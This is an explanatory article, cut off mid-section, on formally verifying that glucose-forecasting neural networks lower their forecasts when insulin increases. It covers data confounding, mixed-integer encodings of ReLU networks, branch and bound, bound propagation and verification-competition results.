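# Formal Verification of Sensitivity in Medical Forecasting Networks under Realistic Inputs

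## Why is accuracy on past patients not enough to trust a forecasting network?

A medical forecasting network is a neural network that uses a patient's recent measurements and treatments to estimate a later measurement, such as blood glucose an hour from now. Developers usually judge such a network by its accuracy: they run it on past records not used in training and measure how far its forecasts are from the actual values. Formal verification instead proves that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finds an input that breaks it. The property of interest here is that if the dose of a drug goes up and everything else stays the same, the forecast should move in the physiologically correct direction.

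Insulin and blood glucose make a good test case because nobody disputes that more insulin lowers glucose. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) applied formal verification to small glucose networks and found that some broke this rule despite ordinary accuracy. This happens mostly because of how people with diabetes eat and dose insulin, and what their devices record.

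### Insulin, glucose and the need for a forecast

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreas cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose from the blood. People with the disease have to take insulin, and the amount they need changes with meals and exercise. The normal range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Too little insulin leaves glucose above this range, which damages organs over the long term. Too much pushes it below the range, and a severe low can cause coma or death.

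A continuous glucose monitor is a sensor worn on the body that measures glucose about every five minutes. An insulin pump delivers both basal and bolus insulin. Basal insulin is a small, continuous dose that offsets the glucose the liver releases between meals. Bolus insulin is a larger single dose that a patient takes for a meal or to correct high glucose. A bolus is usually more than 1 unit, though corrections can be smaller. In the records that Kushner and colleagues used, 98% of the insulin values were basal-sized, below 0.1 units.

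An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, links the monitor to the pump through a control algorithm. The algorithm has to predict glucose levels because injected insulin acts slowly. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* reports that its effect peaks at roughly 90 minutes and can last up to eight hours. The pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. As Kushner and colleagues noted in 2020, commercial systems deliver no hormone that raises glucose, so a patient who has received too much insulin has to eat or drink sugar.

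Many controllers therefore use a forecasting model. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* describes the general scheme, in which the controller runs the model on several candidate doses and delivers the one with the best forecast. The model's inputs for these forecasts have the same glucose history and differ only in insulin, so the choice depends on how the model responds to insulin.

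### A small network and its error score

The basic network in the 2020 study is typical of those that researchers had proposed for the task. It has fourteen inputs: seven glucose readings from the past 30 minutes, five minutes apart, and the seven insulin amounts from the same times. Its single output is glucose 60 minutes ahead. In between are two layers of eight neurons. Each of these hidden neurons multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies the ReLU, the function max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With x for the fourteen inputs, the network F is:

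- h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁)
- h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂)
- F(x) = w₃·h₂ + b₃

Training adjusts the weights and constants, about 200 numbers in all, until the forecasts come close to the recorded values.

To measure accuracy fairly, developers hold some data out of training. Kushner and colleagues trained on 80% of their data and tested on the other 20%, with at least 180 minutes between training and test stretches. They needed the gap because neighbouring glucose readings are so alike that a purely random split puts near-copies of the training data into the test. In *Multi-Hour Blood Glucose Prediction in Type 1 Diabetes*, Kushner, Breton and Sankaranarayanan used a four-hour gap for the same reason and warned that the usual random split tends to give falsely high accuracy.

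The standard score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). For N forecasts ĝᵢ and recorded values gᵢ,

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (gᵢ − ĝᵢ)² ).

Root-mean-square error is measured in mg/dL, and lower is better. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one error of 40 counts as much as four errors of 20. The basic network scored 46 mg/dL, compared with 56 for the naive rule that glucose in an hour will equal glucose now, so by the usual standard the network had learned something useful.

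### Sensitivity, and what held-out records cannot show

Sensitivity is the change in a network's output when one input changes by a stated amount and all others stay the same. For input number j and a change δ, it is

F(x₁, …, xⱼ + δ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ).

If an extra 0.1 units of insulin lowers a glucose forecast from 150 to 147 mg/dL, the sensitivity at that input is −3. A positive sensitivity would mean that the network forecasts higher glucose after more insulin. Kushner and colleagues use "conformance" to mean that a network's response agrees with a known scientific relation, in this case that more insulin does not raise glucose.

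A network's sensitivity changes with its inputs because its ReLU neurons switch on and off, and each pattern of active neurons gives the forecast a different slope. The same extra 0.1 units of insulin can lower the forecast after one glucose history and raise it after another.

Accuracy on held-out records does not show whether a network responds correctly to a change in insulin. Each record holds one insulin history and the glucose that followed it. The data do not include what the patient's glucose would have been after a slightly larger dose, so there is nothing to compare a changed forecast with. A developer can still alter the insulin in each test record and check the sign of the change in the forecast, since the correct sign is known from physiology. This test is easy to run and worth doing, but it covers only the inputs tried, and just ten possible values for each of the fourteen inputs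 give 10¹⁴ combinations.

Verification checks a property over a whole set of inputs, such as every glucose history that stays between 40 and 400 mg/dL combined with every insulin history under some ceiling. It produces either a proof that the property holds for all of them or a concrete input on which it fails. A proof does not cover inputs outside the set, and it does not show that the forecasts are accurate. For example, a network that forecasts 120 mg/dL for everybody would pass a check that the forecast never rises when insulin goes up. Verification therefore adds to held-out testing but cannot replace it.

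### How a network comes to link insulin with rising glucose

Kushner and colleagues trace the error to a common pattern in the data. Patients take large boluses before they eat. The meal then raises their glucose, while the insulin needs an hour or two to bring it down. The bolus is one of the network's inputs, but the meal often is not, because meals are hard to record reliably. Since the bolus correlates with the rise, the network learns to use it to predict higher glucose.

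An invented example shows how a model can learn the wrong effect of insulin without raising its error score. Suppose that within the first hour 10 grams of carbohydrate raise glucose by 30 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers it by 10 mg/dL, and the patient always takes one unit per 10 grams. A 40-gram meal with 4 units then raises glucose by 120 − 40 = 80 mg/dL. A model with insulin as its only input can learn to add 20 mg/dL per unit, which also gives 80. Its forecast will be correct at every meal, even though each unit actually lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL.

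Recording the meals does not necessarily help. If the model gives each gram of food a weight a and each unit of insulin a weight b, any pair with 10a + b = 20 fits the records perfectly, because the grams are always ten times the units. The true pair, a = 3 and b = −10, fits, but so does a = 1 and b = +10, which gives insulin the wrong sign. Only occasions with a different ratio of food to insulin, chiefly correction boluses without a meal, can distinguish between these pairs.

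Real meal records are also much worse than this. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* (Prendin, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) reports that one participant in OhioT1DM, a dataset of twelve people with type 1 diabetes, logged 31 of at least 141 meals. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients*, patients made significant errors in 56% of their carbohydrate estimates for cooked meals. Kushner and colleagues tried to exclude the effects of meals by dropping every stretch of data with a meal between the inputs and the forecast time. This filter misses unlogged meals and, as described, leaves in food eaten during the half hour of inputs. Two of their three networks still learned to predict higher glucose when given more insulin.

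Automated pumps can also cause this mistake, because their controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, an evaluation framework for glucose forecasts, measured this effect in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept. In episodes run by the simulated controller, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher. When they changed only the insulin and held everything else fixed, each extra unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, each extra unit was associated with glucose 7.5 mg/dL higher but lowered it by 3.3 mg/dL when only the insulin changed. A forecaster that closely fits the controller's records is therefore likely to get the sign of insulin's effect wrong, especially for basal insulin.

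The problem persists in models trained on far more data. In *SSMCGM-Stream*, Isaac and Patel (2026) used records from a cohort of 497 people and included meals and exercise among the inputs. Their model matched the accuracy of strong competing models. But when they added insulin to the plan and kept the patient's history fixed, the average forecast rose before it fell. They advise against reading that rise as an effect of insulin, because meals and boluses occur together in the data and only about a third of cases were isolated correction boluses.

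### Why the error score barely registers the mistake

At short horizons, forecast accuracy comes almost entirely from recent glucose. In *MetaboNet-Bench*, Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of model on a collection of public datasets, with and without insulin and carbohydrate data. For forecasts 30 minutes ahead, removing both inputs raised the RMSE of their best model from 19.95 to 20.66 mg/dL, and the other four models' errors rose by no more than that. Because the difference is so small, RMSE is a weak test of whether a model responds correctly to insulin. A wrong response may even lower the error, because a bolus is a good sign that a meal has started, so a model can improve its forecasts by predicting that glucose will rise after insulin. These results are averages over all hours of the day, and the models gained more from the extra inputs after meals. The difference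 could also be larger at longer horizons, since insulin peaks well after 30 minutes.

Prendin and colleagues demonstrated this directly in 2023 by training two recurrent networks on six weeks of data from one OhioT1DM participant, chosen because their meal and insulin logs were the best of the twelve. Both networks took glucose, insulin and carbohydrate as inputs. The only difference was that one had a fixed filter, which converted doses and meals into estimates of the insulin and food still active in the body. On the last ten days of data, the network without the filter was slightly more accurate, with an RMSE of 21.43 against 21.67 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 33.16 against 33.45 mg/dL at 60 minutes.

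They then applied SHAP, a method from game theory that divides each forecast into contributions from the individual inputs. In a linear model, an input's contribution is its weight times its distance from its average value, so a positive contribution from a large dose means that insulin pushes the forecast up. The plain network showed this pattern, whereas in the network with the filter, insulin mainly pushed the forecast down. The plain network had not learned the right sign even from the most complete logs in the dataset. (Other designs train the network towards the right sign, as *Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) does by penalising wrong-signed responses.) SHAP describes a network's behaviour only on the records supplied to it, so it cannot prove how the network will behave on other inputs.

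The difference became practical when Prendin and colleagues put each network into a simple dosing tool. Two hours after a meal, if glucose was above 180, the tool tried a range of doses i and picked the one with the lowest cost

J(i) = (ĝ(i) − 120)² + 10·i²,

where ĝ(i) is the forecast after dose i and 120 mg/dL is the target. They replayed five post-meal periods in a simulation fitted to the patient's own data. With the filtered network and a 30-minute forecast, the tool suggested a median of one correction, and the median share of time between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 60.9% to 80.7%. With the plain network it never suggested any insulin. The formula explains why: if every unit raises a forecast that is already too high, the cheapest dose is zero. One patient and five simulated periods make this an illustration, with no claim to show how common the problem is.

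The error led to too little treatment in that tool because the tool acted only above 180 mg/dL. Without that safeguard, the same formula is dangerous at low glucose. If the invented model from earlier, which adds 20 mg/dL per unit, forecasts 60 mg/dL with no insulin, the controller would minimise (60 − 20i)² + 10i² by giving about 2.9 units, a large dose for a person heading into hypoglycaemia. Since each unit actually lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL, that dose would take it from 60 to about 31 mg/dL within the hour.

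Namazi and Shakeri give the broadest recent evidence that a forecaster can be accurate without being useful. They evaluated eight trained forecasters across four groups of trial patients, with alarm thresholds set to allow about two false alarms per patient per day. The forecasters gave at least 15 minutes' warning of 67.6% of ordinary low-glucose episodes, but of only 49.5% of episodes that began within half an hour of a bolus. A GRU, a type of recurrent network, had the lowest 60-minute RMSE in three of the four groups.

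They then refitted most of the forecasters, including the GRU, to simulated patients and changed the future insulin plan while keeping history and meals the same. Four hours after a change in basal insulin, the GRU had the best result, with the direction of the glucose change right in 9.5% of cases. Five other models were right in 4.7% to 6.1% of cases, and a seventh could not respond to insulin at all because of its design. The predicted direction was right more often for boluses, in 48% to 86% of cases.

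A model could predict the direction of the response correctly and still choose a poor dose. The model that did best on bolus direction, a classical statistical one, picked the best of fourteen bolus options in only 6.25% of episodes. The most successful model did so in 31.25%, while a single fixed option, selected with hindsight, was best in 47.5%. This comparison is harsh because identifying the "best" option requires knowledge of future meals that no real controller has, and the four-hour window may favour large doses by leaving out later lows. Still, a proof that more insulin never raises a forecast would establish only the sign of the response. The size of the response also determines the dose and would need a separate check.

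## How does mixed-integer programming bound a network's output?

A ReLU network takes weighted sums of its inputs and replaces negative numbers with zero. Both steps can be expressed exactly in a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a type of optimisation problem that general-purpose solvers can handle. Finding the highest possible forecast then means maximising the network's output under the program's constraints.

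### Linear programs and switches

A linear program is a problem of choosing values for variables to maximise or minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to linear constraints. For example, maximising x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, y ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0 gives x = 1, y = 3 and a maximum of 7. Such problems are usually easy to solve, even with many thousands of variables. The permitted points form a single region with flat sides and no dents, so any locally best point is also the best overall.

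Linear constraints alone cannot describe a ReLU, because if they allow two points, they also allow every point on the straight line between them. A ReLU turns −1 into 0 and 1 into 1. Any linear constraints that allow both of these input-output pairs also allow the pair halfway between them, which has an output of 0.5 for an input of 0, although the correct output is 0.

A MILP gets around this by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. One variable per neuron, restricted to 0 or 1, is enough to record whether the neuron passes its input on or blocks it.

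### Encoding one neuron

Let p be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, known as its pre-activation, and let z = max(0, p) be the neuron's output. Suppose that p always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe the ReLU with a binary variable a and four constraints:

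- z ≥ p
- z ≥ 0
- z ≤ p − l(1 − a)
- z ≤ u·a

The first two constraints stop z from falling below max(0, p). Something also has to stop it from rising above that value, and the right ceiling depends on the case: z ≤ p for an active neuron and z ≤ 0 for an inactive one. The last two constraints switch between these ceilings. Checking both values of a shows that they work:

- If a = 1, the third constraint becomes z ≤ p. Together with z ≥ p, this gives z = p, and z ≥ 0 then limits this case to p ≥ 0. The fourth constraint, z ≤ u, adds nothing because p never exceeds u.
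- If a = 0, the fourth constraint becomes z ≤ 0. Together with z ≥ 0, this gives z = 0, and z ≥ p then limits this case to p ≤ 0. The third constraint, z ≤ p − l, adds nothing because p is never below l.

At p = 0 both settings are possible, and both give z = 0.

The encoding is exact only if l and u are true bounds. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used the same constraints for networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. They advise making the bounds as narrow as possible without cutting off any real value. Bounds that are too wide only slow the solver, but if l is too high, the constraints exclude some real inputs, one of which could be a counterexample.

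A verifier encodes a whole network by writing one equation for each weighted sum, four constraints for each ReLU, and the linear constraints that define the input set. The basic glucose network of Kushner and colleagues has 16 hidden neurons, so its encoding needs at most 16 binary variables.

### A toy network by hand

A small invented network shows what the encoding achieves. It has two inputs: glucose g, from 0.4 to 4 in hundreds of mg/dL, and insulin v, from 0 to 1 unit. It has two hidden neurons and one output, a glucose forecast in hundreds of mg/dL:

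- h₁ = max(0, g − v)
- h₂ = max(0, v − g + 1)
- F = h₁ + 2h₂

The simplest way to bound F is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one step at a time. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. Here g − v runs from 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 to 4 − 0 = 4, and v − g + 1 runs from −3 to 1.6. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies in [0, 4] and h₂ in [0, 1.6], so F lies in [0, 4 + 2 × 1.6] = [0, 7.2].

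This range is correct but much too wide. An output of 7.2 requires h₁ = 4, which happens only at g = 4 and v = 0, and h₂ = 1.6, which happens only at g = 0.4 and v = 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same g and v. The MILP does, because g and v are single variables that appear in both neurons' constraints.

With only two switches, we can work through every case. The output depends only on d = g − v, which ranges from −0.6 to 4.

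| a₁ | a₂ | Inputs in this case | Output F | Range of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none (d would have to be ≤ 0 and ≥ 1) | – | – |
| 0 | 1 | d ≤ 0 | 2 − 2d | 2 to 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 ≤ d ≤ 1 | 2 − d | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0 | d ≥ 1 | d | 1 to 4 |

The exact range is therefore [1, 4], or 100 to 400 mg/dL. The solver also returns inputs that reach each end, such as g = 4, v = 0 for the maximum and g = 1, v = 0 for the minimum. Anyone can run the network on those inputs to confirm the values.

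When d is below 1, the toy network also wrongly raises its glucose forecast as insulin increases, which is the kind of error sensitivity verification is meant to find. At g = 0.8, for example, increasing insulin from 0 to 0.1 units raises the forecast from 120 to 130 mg/dL. This error cannot be seen from the output range alone. Finding it requires bounding the difference between the outputs of two copies of the network, which is possible using the same constraints.

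### Branch and bound

Sixteen neurons allow at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of switches, which a computer could check one by one, but 300 neurons allow up to about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check. MILP solvers instead use branch and bound, which can rule out large groups of combinations at once.

The solver first relaxes the problem by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The relaxed problem includes every solution of the original, plus some combinations that no real network could produce, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. If that maximum is too high to be useful, the solver picks a switch, splits the problem into one version with the switch at 0 and another with it at 1, and then relaxes and solves each version.

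Suppose a verifier looks for the toy network's maximum using symmetric bounds, as several early tools did: −4 to 4 for the first neuron's pre-activation and −3 to 3 for the second's. The search then goes as follows:

1. The first relaxation gives 6.3, at g = 0.4 and v = 1. The real network's output there is 3.2, so the true maximum lies between 3.2 and 6.3.
2. With a₂ = 0, the relaxation gives 4, at g = 4 and v = 0. The real output there is also 4, so this branch needs no more work.
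3. With a₂ = 1, the relaxation gives 4.9. This is more than 4, so the branch could still contain a better input and the solver splits it again.
4. With a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 0 the maximum is 3.2, and with a₂ = 1 and a₁ = 1 it is 2. Both are below 4, so the solver discards them.

The maximum is 4, and the solver had to solve five linear programs to prove it. With the correct bounds of −0.6 to 4 and −3 to 1.6, the first relaxation gives 4 at g = 4 and v = 0, so the solver doesn't need to split the problem.

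*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pre-activation is either negative or not, so the two versions of the problem created by splitting together cover every input. If a property holds in both versions, it holds in the original problem.

### Why a solver can stop early

Throughout the search, every permitted input belongs to some branch, and each branch has an upper bound. The largest of these bounds is therefore a valid upper bound on the network's output, even if the search stops early. Stopping after step 3 would prove that the toy forecast never exceeds 490 mg/dL, which rules out a forecast above 500. Whether the forecast can exceed 450 would still be unknown, because the best input found by then gives only 400.

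The optimality gap is the difference between the proven bound and the best value found. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis take their guarantees from the solver's optimal value and state that this assumes a gap of zero. If the search stops early, the guarantee has to come from the proven bound, because a better input than the best one found may still exist. Apart from rounding errors, that bound is looser than the final answer but just as trustworthy.

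Some tools set in advance an acceptable gap between the bound and the true maximum. In *Sherlock*, Dutta, Kushner and colleagues alternate a fast search with a slower proof. To find the highest output, the tool starts from a random input and follows the network's slope upward until the output stops rising. It then asks a MILP solver whether any permitted input gives an output higher by at least a chosen tolerance. If one exists, the search resumes from that input; otherwise, the current output plus the tolerance is a proven upper bound. They applied these techniques to a network that forecasts glucose an hour ahead from three hours of readings and doses, and computed insulin amounts that would keep its forecast in the normal range.

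### How tight bounds remove most of the work

Interval arithmetic is fast, and its bounds for the first layer are exact if each input varies independently within its own range. The bounds get looser with each further layer because the method treats neurons as independent even though they depend on the same inputs. It also ignores constraints that link inputs, such as a limit on how far glucose can move in five minutes. A slower method computes each neuron's bounds by solving two linear programs, one to maximise its pre-activation and one to minimise it, with relaxed constraints for the earlier layers.

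Better bounds speed up the search because they tighten every relaxation, as in the toy example, and can also remove binary variables. A neuron's output is always zero if u ≤ 0 and always p if l ≥ 0. Such neurons are called stable and need no binary variable. If the toy network's glucose input ranged only from 2 to 4, for instance, g − v would be at least 1 and v − g + 1 at most 0, so both neurons would be stable and the network would reduce to F = g − v.

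Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten bounds progressively. They try interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only for neurons that it does not show to be stable. They measured the value of this and two other techniques by removing one at a time. The test network had 4,804 ReLUs and classified images of handwritten digits. The verifier had to decide whether any small change to the pixels could alter the classification.

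| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean subproblems explored | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 3.5 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every bound | 7.8 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds computed over all possible images | 58 s | 650 | 0.5% |
| Symmetric bounds | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The third row leaves out about an hour of preparation that all the images shared. Its slowdown shows how much faster a verifier runs when it computes bounds only for the inputs it needs to check. The fourth row shows the effect of the shortcut from the toy example, which made the verifier about 1,300 times slower.

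The number of unstable neurons predicts the running time much better than the network's size does. In the classifier above, an average of 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. A second classifier with the same architecture but different training had 546 and took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first. Size was also a poor guide to running time for Dutta and colleagues' tool. On a single processor core, it bounded a network of 6,845 neurons in under four minutes after exploring one subproblem, but took almost six hours and about 30,000 subproblems to bound a network of 3,822 neurons.

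### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines the two standard terms for a verifier's reliability. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. It gives only an upper bound of 720 mg/dL for the toy forecast, which doesn't establish whether the forecast always stays below 500 mg/dL, so the result is "unknown". Branch and bound with exact ReLU constraints is both sound and complete if it has enough time. Under a time limit, it also sometimes returns "unknown", although Tjeng and colleagues note that raising the limit resolves more cases.

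Testing can miss counterexamples even when an optimiser chooses the inputs. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with a strong gradient-based attack on one of their digit classifiers, allowing fairly large pixel changes. The attack made the classifier fail on 39.2% of the test images. The verifier showed that counterexamples existed for 49.0%, so the attack missed them for about one image in ten.

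*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) summarises the known limits of complete verification. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known complete method can take exponentially long on the hardest cases. For branch and bound, this happens when almost every split leads to two more, so n unstable neurons produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems. For neural networks in general, including those with other kinds of neuron, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

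These limits apply to the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier. But hard cases do occur, and a developer cannot always tell beforehand which networks will produce them.

### From MILP solvers to bound propagation

Liu and colleagues sort verifiers into three overlapping families. Reachability methods push a whole set of inputs through the network layer by layer and check the set that comes out, as interval arithmetic does. Optimisation methods, including MILP, look for the input that comes closest to breaking the property. Search methods split the problem into cases and apply one of the other two methods to each. In a wider review, *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) found 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and counted MILP among eight groups of methods. They list scaling to large and complex models as a persistent problem.

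In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues reported that their MILP verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, then the leading complete verifier, at finding the smallest pixel change that fools a digit classifier. This comparison is rough because they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper. They had firmer evidence that the verifier scales to large networks. On an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, it reached the 20-minute limit for only 0.31% of the test images.

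The fastest verifiers now rely mainly on linear bound propagation. This method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and combines the lines layer by layer, so that the network's output ends up between two linear functions of its input. The toy network is small enough to do this by hand. For the upper bound, each ReLU lies below the line that joins its values at l and u:

- h₁ ≤ 4(g − v + 0.6)/4.6
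- h₂ ≤ 1.6(v − g + 4)/4.6

Adding the first to twice the second gives F ≤ (15.2 + 0.8(g − v))/4.6. This bound is largest at g = 4 and v = 0, where it equals 4.

For the lower bound, a line αp with a slope α between 0 and 1 never exceeds max(0, p). A slope of 1 for both neurons gives F ≥ 2 − (g − v), which can be as low as −2. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and ½ for the second, g and v cancel out, leaving F ≥ 1, the exact minimum. Modern verifiers adjust these slopes automatically to get the best bound.

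On larger networks the lines rarely give exact answers, so verifiers combine them with branch and bound. This is faster than using a MILP solver because combining lines takes only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) can do for many subproblems at once. Koller and colleagues do something similar with zonotopes, symmetric sets that also need only matrix operations. Their method repeatedly removes the inputs it has already proved safe, which leaves less to split. Ren and colleagues save time by examining fewer subproblems. They make several splits at once and go back only if they have skipped too far, which cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 image problems.

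### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual competition runs the leading tools on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound. It proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%). For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a MILP solver, which takes the bounds from its line-based method as input.

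Vibecheck, which also includes a MILP solver, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. In the main track, it solved 3,108 problems and gave no incorrect answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

The results for α,β-CROWN on six sets of problems show what is easy and what is hard:

| Networks | Parameters | Input set | Problems solved |
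|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | every state within stated limits | 12 of 12 |
| Forecasts of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000–262,000 | mostly regions around test records | 62 of 62 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | pixel changes to one image | 18 of 18 |
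| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | pixel changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers chosen for difficulty | not stated | pixel changes to one image | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 problems. Transformers are probably harder partly because they contain operations that are more difficult to bound tightly with straight lines than a ReLU is. Another tool, ACT, reported a proof for all 200 transformer problems. This result calls for some caution because the problem set leaves out most problems with a known counterexample, so it would rarely expose a false proof.

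The last set was designed to be hard. Its creator ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% timed out. Of the set's 60 problems, 18 come from those that timed out and another 18 from those that took more than 100 seconds.

The first three rows are the most relevant to glucose forecasting. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and five inputs, and when researchers first checked them in 2017, some problems took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The basic glucose network has only 16 hidden neurons, so its size is not an obstacle, but its input set could be. That set covers wide ranges of 14 inputs, whereas the image problems allow only small changes to a single picture.

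The competition also adopted a new format for stating properties, VNN-LIB 2.0, which can describe several runs of the same network. The previous version could not directly express how a forecast changes after a little more insulin. One of the new sets contains 50 monotonicity problems on the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample for every one.

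## What did verification find about glucose networks under physiological limits?

In 2020, Kushner and colleagues used a MILP solver to check whether extra insulin could ever raise the forecasts of three small glucose networks. They limited the inputs to glucose readings and insulin doses that they considered physiologically reasonable. Two of the networks failed, and in the worst case an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the forecast by about 25 mg/dL. The third network, whose weights had restricted signs, passed.

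A bound on the forecast alone cannot reveal such an error, as the toy network showed, so the check has to compare the forecasts with and without the extra insulin.

### Stating the property in small steps

The obvious test for a smooth function is its slope: the derivative of the forecast with respect to insulin should never be positive. But a ReLU network has corners where its neurons switch on or off, and it has no derivative there. Kushner and colleagues therefore defined the property with small finite steps and called it δ-monotonicity. Let D be the input set and δ the largest step. The network F is δ-monotonically decreasing in input number j if

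F(x₁, …, xⱼ + s, …, xₙ) ≤ F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ)

for every input x in D and every step s between 0 and δ that keeps the changed input inside D. Despite the word "decreasing", a forecast that stays the same also satisfies the definition. For insulin they set δ to 0.1 units, roughly the upper end of the basal doses in their data.

Checking small dose increases also covers large ones, as long as the range of doses has no gaps. Going from 0 to 5 units takes 50 steps of 0.1, and if the forecast does not rise at any step, it does not rise overall. But if D contained only doses below 0.1 units and doses above 1 unit, no permitted step would cross the gap. A network could then pass the check and still forecast higher glucose after 2 units than after none.

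### Two copies of one network

The twin encoding turns δ-monotonicity into an optimisation problem. The verifier writes out the network's constraints twice, with the same weights in both copies. The copies share every input except number j, where the first copy receives xⱼ and the second receives xⱼ + ε. The solver can choose any shared inputs in D and any ε from 0 to δ, and it maximises the difference

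z = F(x₁, …, xⱼ + ε, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xⱼ, …, xₙ).

The maximum is never negative, because the solver can set ε = 0, which makes the two copies identical. If the maximum is zero, no permitted step raises the forecast from any permitted input, so the network is δ-monotonic. If it is positive, the solver returns the glucose readings, doses and step that produced it as a counterexample.

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the same reasoning in a more general form. It treats verification as a search for the largest violation of a property, such as monotonicity. The method uses proven upper bounds instead of the exact maximum, so it is sound but incomplete. Its formulation fixes one starting input and has to be verified for each in turn, whereas the twin encoding makes the starting input a variable, so one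 problem covers all of them.

The second copy doubles the maximum number of binary variables, so the twin encoding of the basic glucose network, which has 16 hidden neurons, needs up to 32. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, state the general rule that the number of binary variables is, in the worst case, the number of ReLUs times the number of copies.

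### The toy network's sensitivity

The toy network from the previous section shows how the encoding works. Its forecast depends only on d = g − v, glucose minus insulin, and extra insulin lowers d. With δ = 0.1, a full step has these effects:

| d before the extra insulin | Change in the forecast F | In mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0 | +0.2 | +20 |
| 0.1 to 1 | +0.1 | +10 |
| 1.1 to 4 | −0.1 | −10 |

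The ranges between these rows give intermediate values, so the exact maximum of z is +0.2 and the toy network fails. In one counterexample, glucose is 50 mg/dL, and raising insulin from 0.5 to 0.6 units raises the forecast from 200 to 220 mg/dL.

A solver with exact ReLU constraints will find this maximum. Faster methods that relax the constraints can miss it by a wide margin, depending on how they connect the two copies.

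The crudest approach bounds each copy separately. The toy forecast has an exact range of 1 to 4, so two forecasts can differ by at most 3, or 300 mg/dL. This bound is correct but useless, because it comes from comparing a patient whose glucose is 400 mg/dL with another whose glucose is 100, while the question was how the forecast changes when one patient gets a little more insulin.

A better approach makes the copies share their inputs but still relaxes each ReLU separately. This gives a bound of about +2.48, which the solver reaches at g = 1, v = 0 and ε = 0. Both copies then receive the same input, and their real outputs are both 1. The relaxation allows the second copy's output to rise to its upper line, (15.2 + 0.8d)/4.6, which is 3.48 at d = 1, while the first copy's output stays at 1. The resulting difference is 248 mg/dL, even though the two networks and their inputs are identical.

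Banerjee and Singh describe the same weakness in verifiers for image classifiers. If two images can each be misclassified after a small change, but no single change fools the classifier on both, a verifier that treats the two runs separately cannot prove that no shared change exists, because it finds a change that works for each image. Connecting the runs at their inputs helps, but the verifier still loses precision if it ignores that connection when it approximates the hidden layers. Their verifier, RACoon, therefore adjusts the approximations of all the runs together.

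### Following the difference through the network

The remedy is to track the difference between the two copies at every neuron. This works because a ReLU never increases that difference or reverses its sign. If its input rises by 0.1, its output rises by between 0 and 0.1.

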